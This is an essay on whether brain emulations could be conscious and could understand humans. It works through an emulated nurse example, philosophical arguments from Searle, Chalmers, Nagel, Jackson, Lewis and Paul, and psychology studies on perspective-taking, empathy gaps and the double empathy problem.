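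Many critics replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system but still wouldn't know what the symbols meant.

The objection closest to emulation is that the program might copy the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responded by changing the story so that the man opens and closes valves in a huge network of water pipes, laid out like the speaker's neurons, and the right answers come out at the end. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. University of St Andrews' *Objections and Responses* quotes him as saying that a program like this "won't have simulated what matters about the brain, namely its causal properties". He accepted that brains produce minds by physical means,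 and that something else with equivalent causal powers might do so too.

The 2024 fly model illustrates his point. A neuron's voltage in the model is only a stored number, and nothing in the computer has to be at that voltage.

Searle's argument is weaker than it looks, because some simulations produce the real thing. A simulated calculator really adds, although a simulated hurricane can't knock down a tree. To know whether a simulated brain really understands, we would have to know whether understanding is more like addition or more like wind, and the pipe example doesn't settle that. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) points out that it seems just as strange for a hundred billion neurons to produce experience, yet they do.

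#### Duck calls

Caplan, the economist who attacked Hanson's forecasts, argues in an August 2016 post for Econlib that outward signs are an unreliable guide to feelings. People have to rely on them because nobody can observe anyone else's feelings. A diary contains claims to have feelings, and *War and Peace* expresses more complicated feelings than most people ever do, yet people think a mouse is conscious and these books are not, though the mouse expresses only very simple feelings. Responding to what someone does isn't enough either, since nobody wonders whether a chess program starts to feel things on a harder setting. A monk who has vowed to keep silent and never change his expression gives almost no signs, but nobody doubts that he is conscious. Caplan thinks AI enthusiasts assume that anything showing the outward signs of feeling has feelings, even though the world is already full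 of things that show those signs without feeling anything.

Several readers objected that no book or game comes close to mimicking a person, which would require rich and varied responses to whatever people said. A duck call also has nothing duck-like inside it, so Caplan's examples are a better argument against a language model trained on the nurse's letters than against an emulation of her brain.

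Hanson finds Caplan's position arbitrary. In a comment on another Econlib post, he said it reserves consciousness for creatures with many atoms "whose nuclei have exactly eight protons", that is, oxygen. In *Beware Concept Intuitions* (Overcoming Bias), he adds that human concepts evolved to be useful to our ancestors and may not match the basic categories of the universe. Caplan had written for Econlib in 2009 that he and Hanson disagree about priors, meaning what each finds believable before looking at any evidence. That seems accurate, and it would explain why they were still arguing seven years later.

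Whether emulations would be conscious matters a great deal for how people should treat them. Caplan has said that they would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder, and he expects people to treat them much like video-game characters. In *Replication Ethics* (2019), the physicist Adrian Kent takes no side on whether they would be conscious, but says that if they weren't, they would presumably have no ethical weight.

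### What Mandelbaum concedes and denies

In *Everything and More* (2022), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum makes the most careful sceptical case about emulation in particular. He grants, for the sake of argument, that everything mental is physical, and he agrees that nobody has a conclusive argument against emulation. He doesn't think the lack of a body is a serious obstacle, since anyone who could copy a whole brain could also supply it with inputs and outputs.

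He also concedes that two of the three main theories of consciousness support the idea that emulations could be conscious. On the higher-order thought theory, a mental state is conscious when the mind has a thought about it. On the global workspace theory, a state is conscious when many other processes, such as reasoning and speech, can use it. Both theories explain consciousness by what a state does, so it shouldn't matter whether the state occurs in neurons or chips.

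The exception is the biological theory, which Ned Block defends. On this theory, consciousness depends on the particular machinery of the brain, including the way neurons convert electrical signals into chemical ones and back. One of Block's arguments uses an experiment in which people briefly see twelve letters in three rows of four. They seem to see all twelve, but they can name only three or four. But if the experimenter picks any row after the letters disappear, they can name three or four letters from that row. Block infers that people experience more than they can use, so a state can't be conscious just because other processes can use it. Other researchers interpret the experiment differently. Mandelbaum claims only that nobody has ruled out the biological theory.

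He denies that a wiring diagram would be enough to copy a mind. Neuromodulators, which are chemicals that change how neurons behave, can silence a whole circuit or switch it on. In the nematode worm *C. elegans*, they affect every neuron and every synapse. Drugs can make people sleepy, calm or excited, probably without changing any of their wiring. An emulation therefore has to include some of the brain's chemistry, and the finer the detail it needs, the harder it will be to make.

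Supporters of emulation can accept all of this. The 2025 survey already defines an emulation by its internal causal dynamics, and the fly model's lack of neuropeptides is a known fault. Mandelbaum argues convincingly against copying only the wiring, but he has to rely on the biological theory to argue against a copy that also reproduces what the chemicals do.

He then argues that an emulation without feelings might have no desires, because wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. Without desires it would have no reason to do anything, and perhaps no beliefs either, since many philosophers think a belief is partly a state that combines with desires to cause action. Emulations like this would be "giant calculators" that nobody knew how to motivate. On this account, an unfeeling copy of the nurse wouldn't do her rounds at all.

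But that depends on why she has no feelings. If the technicians left out the chemistry of motivation, she might sit still, because part of the mechanism that makes people act would be missing. If they reproduced all the effects of that chemistry, whatever made the original nurse get up would make the emulation get up too. Mandelbaum could still say that she had no real desires, even though she would get up and change dressings.

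### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers gives the best-known argument that a sufficiently detailed copy would be conscious. A system's functional organization is the pattern of causes and effects among its parts. Chalmers claims that if two systems share this pattern in enough detail to determine everything they are disposed to do, they have the same experiences, whatever they are made of.

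Suppose a robot could have the same organization as a man but no experience. The man is at a basketball game, looking at bright red and yellow uniforms, and he has a throbbing headache. Engineers replace his neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did, so his behaviour never changes. When no neurons are left, he is the same as the robot.

By assumption, his experience has gone. It may have vanished all at once, in which case replacing a single neuron ended his entire experience of a noisy, colourful stadium. Chalmers thinks this very unlikely, because known laws of nature don't contain such sudden breaks, and any particular cut-off point would be arbitrary.

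The other possibility is that the man's experience faded. Chalmers calls the man at the halfway stage Joe. Joe sees a tepid pink where he used to see bright red, and his headache is now a twinge. But he still says and judges that the uniforms are dazzling and his head is pounding, because judging is part of what his brain does and its organization hasn't changed. Joe is sane and attentive, yet he is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing, and he can't find out. Chalmers finds it far more plausible that the robot's experience is as rich as the man's was.

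Searle imagined that a patient whose neurons were being replaced by chips would notice his experience fading. The patient wants to cry out that he is going blind, but hears his own voice calmly say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could produce this horrified thought, because his remaining neurons behave as they would have anyway and the chips do what the replaced neurons would have done.

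In a second version, Chalmers asks whether chips could change an experience instead of removing it, so that red things looked blue. If they could, engineers could install a switch between part of someone's brain and its silicon copy. Each time they flipped it, an apple would look a different colour to him, and he wouldn't notice. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, doesn't find this absurd. If the front of the brain gets the same signals as before, the person might well miss a real change when he introspects. Chalmers now prefers the version with Joe.

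#### What the argument assumes

Chalmers presents this as a plausibility argument, not a proof. He assumes that a chip could do everything a neuron does, and that what people believe about their experience depends on how their brains work. Above all, he assumes that a rational, attentive person can't be completely wrong about their own experience.

The argument uses gradual replacement only to reach its conclusion, so it still applies if technicians scan a brain all at once, as they would in practice. But the emulation has to be detailed enough. An early emulation without neuromodulators wouldn't share the original brain's organization, so the argument wouldn't apply to it.

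An emulation would also differ from a brain made of chips, because it would probably be a program that calculates the state of each neuron in turn. Chalmers responds by imagining that tiny people who pass each other signals replace the neurons. Each person then takes on more and more neurons, until one person does all the work from written records. Chalmers thinks the experience survives as long as the causal organization does, although it belongs to the whole system and not to the person doing the work. That person is in nearly the same position as the man in Searle's room, and some people who accept that a brain made of chips would have experience will probably reject this further step.

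Chalmers considers an objection about patients who are blind but insist that they can see. He replies that their reasoning is damaged and Joe's isn't. According to Andreas Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025), Block disagrees because Joe's introspection is giving completely wrong results, which looks like damage. Chalmers calls Joe healthy because his organization is normal, but whether that is enough is the point in dispute. Block's objection seems right, though Mogensen suspects that someone could repair Chalmers's argument.

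Mogensen himself answers that Joe's experience may never fade. Suppose someone replaces the metal in a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, a speck at a time. At some stage there is no definite answer to whether the statue is still a bronze, but it never becomes a bronze of anybody else. He suggests that an experience might be a pattern of activity across the whole brain. If so, replacing neurons with chips would make it less and less clear that the pattern still counted as brain activity, but would never turn a bright red experience into a pink one. Halfway through, there would be no definite answer to whether Joe was seeing bright red or experiencing nothing, so he wouldn't be a conscious person who was wrong about what he saw.

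This requires borderline cases of consciousness, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to accept. Mogensen replies that humans evolved from single cells by small steps, and that it would be incredible if consciousness had appeared at one exact point along the way.

Mogensen also has to deal with the case where engineers replace only Joe's visual neurons. One would expect Joe to then be blind without noticing, which is the kind of mistake Mogensen wants to avoid. He answers that neurons contribute to experience only as parts of the whole pattern. But then replacing Joe's visual neurons could make it unclear whether he still had a headache, which is also hard to believe. Mogensen has shown that one can consistently hold that consciousness needs a living brain, though he doesn't claim to have shown that this view is true.

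### An unfeeling nurse on the ward

Suppose the sceptics are right, and the emulated nurse is a faithful copy except that she feels nothing. She can still predict that the man will send back his supper, because her mental simulation of him produces the same prediction whether or not she feels anything.

She can also say that he wants to go home and is making a mistake, and she will be right as often as the original nurse was. Searle would say that her words mean nothing to her, and Mandelbaum might doubt that she believes them, but the surgeon would find her notes as useful as the original nurse's.

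She would lack the felt part of empathy. She could describe the smell of gravy in the corridor and the dread of the first mouthful, but she wouldn't feel that dread again as she spoke. Her emulated stomach might tighten as she lifted the lid off the plate, and her voice might soften, but she wouldn't feel moved. Sympathy is harder to classify, because she would still spend her break looking for something he could keep down. If concern for someone's good means reliably acting for it, she would have it, but many people would say that concern has to be felt.

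An emulation might comfort a patient very well until he learned that she was an emulation. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, mention an "artificial empathy paradox", in which people stop valuing a machine's empathy once they learn that it is artificial. The patient would lose that comfort because of what he believed about her, so this could happen even if she were conscious.

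### Whether understanding requires consciousness

Some people would say that this nurse understands her patient but doesn't feel anything, and others that she doesn't understand him at all. Chen and colleagues offer a way to sort out disputes like this. They imagine two programs that predict how far an object will fall in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of measurements and gets 83% of a test right. The other uses Newton's equation, ignores air resistance and gets 76%. People who think understanding consists of getting things right will prefer the table, at least on that test, while those who think it consists of having the right internal model will prefer the equation.

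Chen and colleagues add two conditions that some people place on understanding. The first is a suitable history. A therapy program that has spent months talking to a patient called Alex may seem to understand her, but not a stranger just like her. The second is felt experience. The emulated nurse meets the ability condition and has the same internal model as the original. That model has a suitable history, since it came from a woman who was sick during her pregnancy, so the emulated nurse fails only if understanding requires feeling.

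Philosophers used to dismiss that requirement, but some now take it more seriously. They argue, for example, that imagining something can deepen a person's understanding of it. Someone may know that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and still learn something from seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. The argument seems stronger for grief, because understanding a widow plausibly involves putting oneself in her place and having some experience of what grief is like.

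There are good reasons for doubt too. People often feel that they understand something when they don't, so at least the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether someone understands. Experience might also be needed to build an understanding but not to have one. Chen and colleagues suggest that perhaps nobody can form a good model of love without having loved, but that understanding love consists of having the model. The unfeeling nurse would then lose no understanding, because the original nurse had already had the feelings needed to form it. A program that wasn't copied from anyone would understand less, if Thomas Nagel and Frank Jackson are right that some facts about an experience are available only to those who have had it.

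The dispute is partly about how to use the word "understand", but it matters to the man on the ward. The unfeeling nurse is enough if he only wants someone to work out why he can't eat, but however well she behaves, she can't help if he wants someone with him to know what this is like.

### Remembering having been human

An emulation could raise the same doubts about biological humans. *Two Dimensionalism about Other Minds* (2025), an essay on Schwitzgebel's blog, describes a common reason for believing that other people are conscious: they resemble oneself in both behaviour and body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* likewise notes that people appeal to being "made of the same stuff". An emulation and a human are made of different stuff, so a conscious emulation who had read Searle could wonder whether experience needs silicon, and whether a human who seems afraid is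 only acting that way.

An emulation remembers having a biological body and feeling pain in it. Whether these memories count as evidence depends on who is using them and for what.

She would say that everything felt the same as before, but an unfeeling copy would say the same thing, so her statement shouldn't change anyone else's mind about whether she is now conscious. Chalmers likewise says there is no point in running his own experiment, because everyone knows that the subject will report no change.

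An emulation's memory is more useful as evidence that humans are conscious. Noah Smith points out in Noahpinion's *The moderately easy problem of consciousness* that nobody can prove they were aware even five minutes ago, because someone could have created them since then with false memories. That doubt about memory applies equally to everybody, so it gives an emulation no special reason to distrust her past.

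A conscious emulation does have one special reason to doubt that she felt anything before the scan. The scan copied the records in a human brain, and a record of dread might not show whether anyone felt it. She can't rule out from memory that the brain stored the racing heart and the words "I was terrified" without any feeling, because she might feel dread when she recalls them now and assume that she felt it then.

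It is still unlikely that humans feel nothing, because an emulation who believed this would have no good explanation of where the words for feelings came from. Humans were talking about dread and pain long before anyone made an emulation. If they had never felt either, it would be very odd that their descriptions fitted her own feelings so well. A sceptic could answer that the brain's organization would produce such talk with or without feeling, but few people find that a good reason to doubt that their neighbours have feelings.

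Biological humans can't use this argument about the emulated nurse, because they can easily explain everything she says about her feelings without assuming that she has any. She got the words, and the habit of using them, from the woman she was copied from, who had feelings. The nurse therefore has good reason to believe that the man in the bed is afraid, but he has less reason to believe that she has ever felt anything.

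## Whether one must have had an experience to understand it

Suppose the emulated nurse is conscious and the man in the bed accepts this. He may still doubt that someone who hasn't eaten for years can know what it is like to dread a meal, and she may doubt that he could ever understand why she hates it when the technicians pause her.

The first two views differ on whether one must have had an experience to understand it. One is that emulations would understand humans because they were once human, which assumes that living a human life teaches something that is hard or impossible to learn by watching. The other is that watching is enough to learn everything that matters. Philosophers have mostly argued the point through thought experiments. Psychologists have tested the more modest claim that people who have had an experience judge others more accurately, or more kindly, than people who haven't.

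### A bat and a tomato

In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), Thomas Nagel chose bats because they almost certainly have experiences but find their way by echolocation, a sense that humans lack. A woman can imagine hanging upside down in an attic and catching moths in her mouth, but Nagel argued that this tells her only what it would be like for her to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. He didn't think studying the bat's brain would reveal this either, because science aims at descriptions that can be understood from any point of view, while an experience exists only from a particular point of view.

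Nagel thought one person can know what another's experience is like if the two are similar enough for the first to take up the second's point of view. Whether emulations and humans can understand each other in this way therefore depends on how similar they are, which can change. A newly emulated nurse is about as similar to her human patient as any other nurse is. After a century without a stomach, she would be less similar. But because she once had one, she would still be better placed to understand her patient than a human, who has never had sonar, is to understand a bat.

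Emulations seem easier for biological humans to understand than bats are, because an emulation's experiences are of familiar kinds unless someone gives it a new sense. An emulation experiences nothing while it is paused, so humans aren't missing any knowledge of how a pause feels. They haven't had the worry beforehand or the discovery afterwards that time has passed, but someone who has had a general anaesthetic knows something close to both. Running at a thousand times human speed would presumably feel normal too, except that everyone else would seem to have stopped.

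Being copied has no parallel in human experience. An emulation might wake to find someone else with the same childhood and the same husband, and an equal claim to both. She might feel jealous or relieved, which are ordinary feelings, but no human has ever felt them for that reason.

Frank Jackson's thought experiment removes the difference in biology. Mary, in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), is a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From books and a black-and-white screen she has learned every physical fact about colour vision, including what light does to the retina and why people call tomatoes red. Then somebody lets her out and she sees a ripe tomato. Jackson argued as follows:

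1. Before her release, Mary knew all the physical facts about seeing colour.
2. On her release, she learns a fact about seeing colour.
3. So some facts about seeing colour aren't physical.

Jackson later gave up the conclusion. Many philosophers who reject it still accept that Mary learns something, and say that she comes to know an old fact in a new way. In a second paper, from 1986, Jackson pointed out that her discovery is partly about other people, because she now realises how limited her idea of their experience had been. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that being able to predict people's behaviour is enough to understand them, because Mary could already predict everything that anyone would say or do about a tomato, and had complete information about their brains.

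An emulation can remember what it was like to be a biological human, though it no longer lives as one. A biological human who wonders what it is like to meet their own copy has no such memory to draw on. In that respect they resemble Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and has never seen colour.

### Skills instead of facts

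In *What Experience Teaches* (1988), David Lewis developed an idea of Laurence Nemirow's and argued that Mary gains abilities, not information, when she sees the tomato. She can now remember seeing red, imagine it, and recognise it when she sees it again. Similarly, a book can't teach someone to ride a bicycle, but people don't conclude from this that books must leave out some fact about bicycles.

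Earl Conee objected in 1994 that a person can have the knowledge without the abilities. Someone who can't imagine colours still knows what red is like while she is staring at a tomato. Some people report that they can't form mental images at all, and hardly anyone doubts that they know what red looks like. The objection seems right about imagining, so Lewis's account is probably incomplete, but it is still useful here because it suggests how an emulation could lose touch with human life without noticing.

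Skills fade when people don't use them. The emulated nurse may still be able to say centuries later that she was sick for nine weeks of her pregnancy, because she can keep a record of that fact. By then, her ability to call up the nausea could have weakened, and the record wouldn't show it.

Lewis also thought that having an experience is only the practical way to learn what it is like, and that a surgeon could give a person the same knowledge by making the same changes to their brain. This is fantasy for biological humans but somewhat less so for emulations, since technicians could edit the file. On Hanson's assumptions, though, they wouldn't understand brains well enough to know what to edit. It would be easier for the nurse to ask a copy of herself, if somebody had saved one on her first morning.

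If Lewis is right, a program that was never human could have all the information about the man on the ward and lack only certain skills. Whether lacking them would make it care for him badly depends on how much those skills help people judge each other.

### Choosing what one cannot imagine

L. A. Paul applied the same problem to decisions. In *Transformative Experience* (2014) she discusses experiences that teach a person something she couldn't have learned otherwise and also change what she cares about. Her main example is having a first child. Under the standard theory of rational choice, a woman deciding whether to have a child should estimate how good each outcome would be for her, multiply by its probability and add up the results. Paul argues that a childless woman can't do this, because how good having a child would be for her depends on what having that child would be like, which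 she can't know in advance.

L. A. Paul's most vivid example is an offer to become a vampire. Everyone who has accepted says it is marvellous, but they are judging it with the tastes they acquired by becoming vampires.

An offer to become an emulation would be very similar. If thousands of emulations said they were glad they did it, a biological woman still couldn't tell whether she would find the life good by her present standards or whether becoming emulations had changed theirs. Selection would also skew their reports, since emulations who hated the life would get less work and be copied less, leaving fewer of them to say so.

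Paul's critics reply that people can rely on evidence from others. If nine in ten people much like someone are glad they had an experience, she has good reason to expect that she will be glad too, whatever it is like. Paul accepts that nobody needs to be eaten by a shark to know that it would be bad. But she thinks that someone who makes such a personal choice by statistics is no longer deciding from her own point of view. Paul may be right, but her objection is about how people should run their own lives. Evidence from others can still help people care for someone else. For example, a biological nurse who has read that most emulations hate being paused without warning knows enough to warn them.

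Paul's argument also applies to the emulation. The emulated nurse may find it hard to compare her two lives even though she has lived both. A mother who remembers her Saturdays before she had children may be unable to recall why a lie-in mattered so much. Similarly, if becoming an emulation changes what the nurse cares about, she could remember everything she did when she was afraid of dying and no longer understand why death had frightened her so much.

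### Imagining a person's view and asking for it

The experiments all involve biological humans judging other biological humans. They can show how much a judge's own experience helps when the judge already has much in common with the person being judged.

Eyal, Steffel and Epley (*Perspective Mistaking*, 2018) ran 25 experiments to test whether people judge another person more accurately when told to put themselves in that person's shoes. In each experiment, some participants received that instruction, and others received none or a suggestion to use whatever strategy they liked. The researchers also described some of the experiments to 336 people, 68% of whom predicted that participants who put themselves in the other person's shoes would be more accurate.

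The first 15 experiments used standard tests with strangers, such as naming the emotion in a photographed face or telling a real smile from a fake one. Among 1,103 people, those told to take the other person's perspective did slightly worse, by 0.26 standard deviations. The next nine used richer material. People predicted how much their partners liked bowling or washing up, and strangers who had just chatted predicted each other's taste in jokes. The instruction again slightly reduced accuracy on the main measure. Over all 25 experiments the loss was 0.23 standard deviations, so an average person given the instruction would rank about 59th in accuracy among 100 people not given it.

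The final experiment added a condition in which participants could question their partners. One member of each of 104 couples predicted how the other would rate 20 statements, for example that police should use whatever force is necessary to keep order. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about the statements, then had to translate the answers into predicted ratings.

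| What the predictor did first | Average error on a 7-point scale | Exactly right, out of 20 | Thought they had got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about every statement | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Asking about every statement improved accuracy by 1.50 to 2.28 standard deviations, depending on the measure, which is a very large effect for psychology. The couples had been together for ten years on average, and hardly any of them seemed to notice how much their method had affected their accuracy.

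These results count less than they seem to against the idea that people understand each other by using their own minds as models. As Eyal and colleagues point out, the people without the instruction were also working out what someone else thought, and they had human minds to do it with. The experiments tested whether extra effort helps, but not whether participants would predict worse without their own experience of bowling.

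In seven of the experiments, some participants had to assume that the other person saw things exactly as they did. This made their predictions much more self-centred but not significantly less accurate. Stephen Hoch found in 1987 that married couples would have predicted each other better if they had assumed that they agreed. Projection works well between people who are alike. A new emulation could therefore use it to predict humans as successfully as the original nurse did, but her predictions would become less accurate as she grew less like them.

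Asking worked, which seems to support the behavioural view, since a program that was never human can ask questions too. But it helped only with the statements that the couples discussed. Those who discussed half of them did no better than anyone else on the other half, partly because the researchers had picked statements with little connection to each other. Opinions about the police are also easy to put into words. When a patient says "I just don't fancy it", the nurse still has to work out whether he feels nausea or dread, or just dislikes the gravy.

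There is some evidence that sharing someone's experience at the time helps in understanding it. Eyal and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhou, Majka and Epley (2017) in which people guessed how someone had felt about emotional pictures. Those who looked at the same pictures were much more accurate than those who watched a video of the person's face, although people tended to overrate how well they could read the face. An emulation can look at the picture that upset a patient, but it would need a taste sensor to taste his soup.

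Simulating someone else's experience can mislead, however. A sighted woman who walks around a room in a blindfold learns what it is like to have just lost her sight, which is a poor guide to the life of someone who was born blind. A biological human who spent an afternoon waiting 17 minutes for each reply might similarly misjudge life for emulations that run fast. In a later review, *Through a looking glass darkly* (2019), Epley and Eyal conclude that taking someone's perspective, or watching their behaviour more closely, probably improves accuracy "only in very specific circumstances", and they recommend asking the person.

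### People who have been through it

An emulation might understand humans accurately without being kind to them. Having suffered something often does make a person kinder to others who are suffering it, as most people assume. *Suffering and Compassion* (Lim and DeSteno, 2015), for example, links more severe past hardship with greater compassion. But shared experience seems to leave one group of people worse off.

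*Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care* (Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren, 2015) examines how people judge someone who fails at a hardship they got through themselves. Its first study took place at a "polar plunge" in Chicago, where people pay to jump into icy water in March. The researchers told 54 participants about Pat, who had mentally prepared for the plunge, stood in the cold in his swimming trunks and gone home without jumping in. Half heard about him before their own plunge and half within a week after it. Those who had already jumped felt less compassion for him (3.5 against 4.6 on a 7-point scale, a difference of 0.65 standard deviations) and more contempt (3.0 against 1.9, a difference of 0.79 standard deviations).

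The jumpers may only have found out that the water wasn't so bad. To test this, the researchers used a tiring test in which students memorised one nine-digit number after another for 20 minutes. The 135 participants judged an employee who had given up halfway through the same test. People who were still in the middle of it rated his competence at 54 out of 100, people who had never taken it at 47, and people who had finished it a week earlier at 42. Those in the middle of the test and those who had finished it had the same information about how hard it was, so information can't explain the gap between their ratings.

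A survey of 227 Americans found the same order for unemployment. It used a story about a man who couldn't find work and started selling drugs. People who were unemployed felt the most compassion for him, followed by people who had never been unemployed, and then people who had been unemployed but had found a job. The last group also thought unemployment was easier to overcome, which statistically accounted for part of the difference in compassion.

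Ruttan and colleagues think this happens because a survivor knows that she managed it and can't recall how bad it felt.

Their study of bullying, with 323 participants, shows how narrow the effect is. When a bullied teenager lashed out and injured other students, participants who had been bullied felt less compassion for him than those who hadn't, by 0.44 standard deviations. When he endured the bullying, they thought better of him than the others did. When he committed the same violence out of grief for a dead sibling, whether participants had been bullied made no difference. Few people predict this. Of 112 people asked which of two teachers would go easier on the violent student, 99 chose the one who had overcome bullying.

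The effects are moderate, and all the judgements were about people in stories. In the unemployment and bullying studies, the researchers also couldn't choose who had the experience, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The polar plunge and memory test studies don't have that problem, and their effects were in the same direction.

An emulated nurse would remember hardships from her human life, such as making herself eat while sick during pregnancy. If having endured a hardship affects emulations as it affects biological humans, she may be warmer than a colleague without that experience towards a nauseated patient who forces down his soup, and cooler towards one who sends it back. Biological humans have never been paused, so if a new emulation panicked before her first pause, they might be more patient with her than older emulations who had been paused thousands of times.

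#### Ten minutes out of the water

The second half of the explanation, that people can't bring back how bad something felt, rests on a larger body of research into "empathy gaps", which the economist George Loewenstein described in 1996. People who aren't hungry, tired, frightened or in pain tend to underestimate how strongly these states affect people who are in them, including themselves at other times.

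Loran Nordgren, who co-wrote the polar-plunge study, has tested this for two kinds of pain. In 2011, he, McDonnell and Loewenstein reported that people with an arm in ice water judged the use of cold in interrogation more severely than people who were comfortable. People who had taken their arm out only about ten minutes earlier judged it much as people who had never put an arm in did.

Nordgren, Banas and MacDonald (2011), in *Empathy gaps for social pain*, found something similar for rejection. In four of their five studies, they made some volunteers feel excluded, then asked them all how painful such experiences are. Those who hadn't just been excluded gave lower estimates, both for others and for their own past. In the fifth study, middle-school teachers who were feeling social pain recommended more help for bullied pupils and harsher punishment for the bullies. According to Kellogg Insight's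 *Downplaying Social Pain*, exclusion made people more sensitive to exclusion but not to other unpleasant experiences.

A gap between two groups' estimates doesn't show which group is wrong, since people in pain might be exaggerating. The ice-water researchers ran another experiment to check and concluded that the comfortable people were underestimating the pain, but that may not always be the case.

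If ten minutes is enough for a person to lose her sense of how bad the cold was, an emulated nurse's memories of hunger would do little to help her feel what a hungry patient feels, even on her first day. The same is true of a biological nurse who has just eaten, but she will be hungry again in a few hours, so she is reminded several times a day. An emulated nurse would be reminded only if she asked to be. Technicians could give her the signals of an empty stomach before each shift, and the results suggest that this would help her patients more than her memories would.

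Repeating an experience can also make it harder to judge how a newcomer will react. Ruttan and colleagues cite 2014 work by Troy Campbell and others in which people who had heard the same joke many times became worse at predicting how funny it would be to someone new, apparently because they didn't allow for how far their own reaction had faded. An emulation who had made and lost ten thousand short-lived copies could be especially bad at judging how a newcomer would feel about making and losing her first.

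### When two kinds of mind misread each other

Research on autism comes closest to a comparison between two kinds of mind. In 2012 Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, argued that autistic and non-autistic people fail to understand each other because each side expects the other to think and communicate as it does. He called this the double empathy problem. Psychologists had long treated the difficulties between the two groups as a fault on the autistic side.

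Some of the evidence fits his view well. *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which non-autistic people had trouble reading autistic people's faces and mental states. In others, observers from each group predicted their own group's movements more accurately than the other group's.

Catherine Crompton's team had tested the idea directly in 2020 with a version of the children's game of telephone. A researcher told a story to one person, who repeated it to the next, and so on down a chain. *Investigating Markers of Rapport in Autistic and Nonautistic Interactions* reports that the 72 participants were divided equally between autistic chains, non-autistic chains and mixed chains in which the two alternated. Autistic chains kept as much of the story as non-autistic ones, while mixed chains lost it significantly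 faster. The study became well known because it suggested that the communication trouble came from the mismatch between autistic and non-autistic people.

The team then repeated the experiment with 311 people in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas, and published its predictions and methods in advance. This time the mixed chains did as well as the others. The data favoured a model with no difference between the kinds of chain by a factor of about 8 for a fictional story and 125 for a factual passage. Autistic chains lost details of the fictional story slightly faster than non-autistic ones. The team had not predicted this, and the difference only just reached statistical significance.

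Unlike the earlier study, the later one had shorter chains, a new story that participants heard on video, and some participants who didn't know whether the others were autistic. Crompton and colleagues doubt that these changes would affect mixed chains in particular. They think the greater variety of participants is a likelier explanation, because differences in age, gender and background may have masked the effect of autism. They also suggest that younger autistic participants may have worked harder to hide their autism.

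The larger study deserves more weight. It supports half of Milton's case, since autistic people again did about as well with each other as non-autistic people did, at least on the main comparison. But it doesn't support the idea that information always gets lost when the two groups talk. People telling the story in non-autistic chains did rate their rapport with the listener about 36 points higher, on a 500-point scale, than those in mixed chains. So people can feel less at ease with someone and still pass on just as much information.

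Retelling a story isn't the same as understanding a person, and everyone in these chains got hungry, slept at night and lived at the same speed. Emulations and humans might differ much more. But every first-generation emulation used to be a biological human, whereas no autistic participant used to be non-autistic. At first, emulations should therefore find it easier to understand humans than humans find it to understand emulations. Milton's warning about blame still applies. When an emulation and a human misunderstand each other, people will be inclined to say that the emulation has lost touch with human life, because humans set the standard, even though sometimes the problem will be that the human never understood the emulation's life.

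### Testing the same mind twice

Technicians could compare an emulated person with herself as she was a century earlier, which no experiment on biological humans can do. They would save an emulated nurse on her first morning and let a copy live for a hundred subjective years, which would take about five weeks at a thousand times human speed. Then they would start the saved version and give both nurses the same task, such as predicting how 200 patients will answer questions about food, pain and going home. The patients would have changed very little in five weeks, so any difference between the nurses' predictions would come from what the copy had lived through.

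More copies would help to separate the causes. One could spend the century with an artificial stomach and another without one. One could study new recordings of patients throughout, while another had no contact with humans. The technicians should also test biological nurses and a program that was never human, and run each test both with and without a chance to question the patients first.

If having had an experience matters, the new copy should predict better than the program, especially for patients who can't explain themselves, and the older copy with a stomach should predict better than the one without. If watching behaviour is enough, the program should catch up with the new copy once it has seen enough patients, and the nurse should lose little accuracy over a century without a stomach as long as she keeps watching patients. The results on remembered hardship suggest that the older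 nurse might predict patients as well as ever but be harder on them. The test would detect this only if it measured her concern for the patients separately from her accuracy.

Nagel and Jackson would not accept any test score as proof that someone knows what an experience is like. Jackson's Mary would have got full marks on any test of what people say about tomatoes before she had ever seen one, so perfect predictions wouldn't show that the older nurse still knew what dread is like.

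A simpler experiment could test whether people must live as emulations to understand how emulations feel. Before their scans, volunteers would predict how emulations feel about their first pause and their first meeting with a copy. After going through both themselves, they would make the same predictions about a new group of emulations. Any improvement could come from having had the experiences or from talking to other emulations, so a second group of volunteers should stay biological and spend just as long asking emulations about them.

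## How well each side could examine the other

Researchers can compare an emulated nurse with herself a century earlier only if technicians saved a copy of her at the time. Nobody can save a copy of a biological patient, so each question he answers can affect his later answers. If his surgeon asks on Tuesday whether he would accept a second operation and asks again on Wednesday in gentler words, he may have lain awake thinking about his first answer, and the surgeon can't tell whether a different answer is due to the new wording or the night's thought.

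Researchers can't test two wordings of a question on the same biological human under identical conditions, so they use groups. For example, they might ask 100 patients a blunt version and 100 others a gentle version, then compare the average responses. This shows how wording affects patients in general, but not how a particular patient would have answered the other version. With an emulation, technicians can start the same file twice, ask a different version each time, and get both answers.

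Hanson suggests using such "split tests" to find unconscious biases. Suppose a hospital suspects that its emulated nurse gives less pain relief to patients with foreign names. Technicians start her from a saved moment, show her a chart and record whether she gives the stronger drug. They then restart her from the same moment and show her the same chart with only the name changed. Small random events inside the emulation could tip a close decision, so they run each version 1,000 times. If she gives the stronger drug 640 times under one name and 590 times under the other, a gap that large would arise about one time in fifty if the name made no difference. The test could not be repeated this way on a biological nurse, because she would recognise the chart by the second or third showing.

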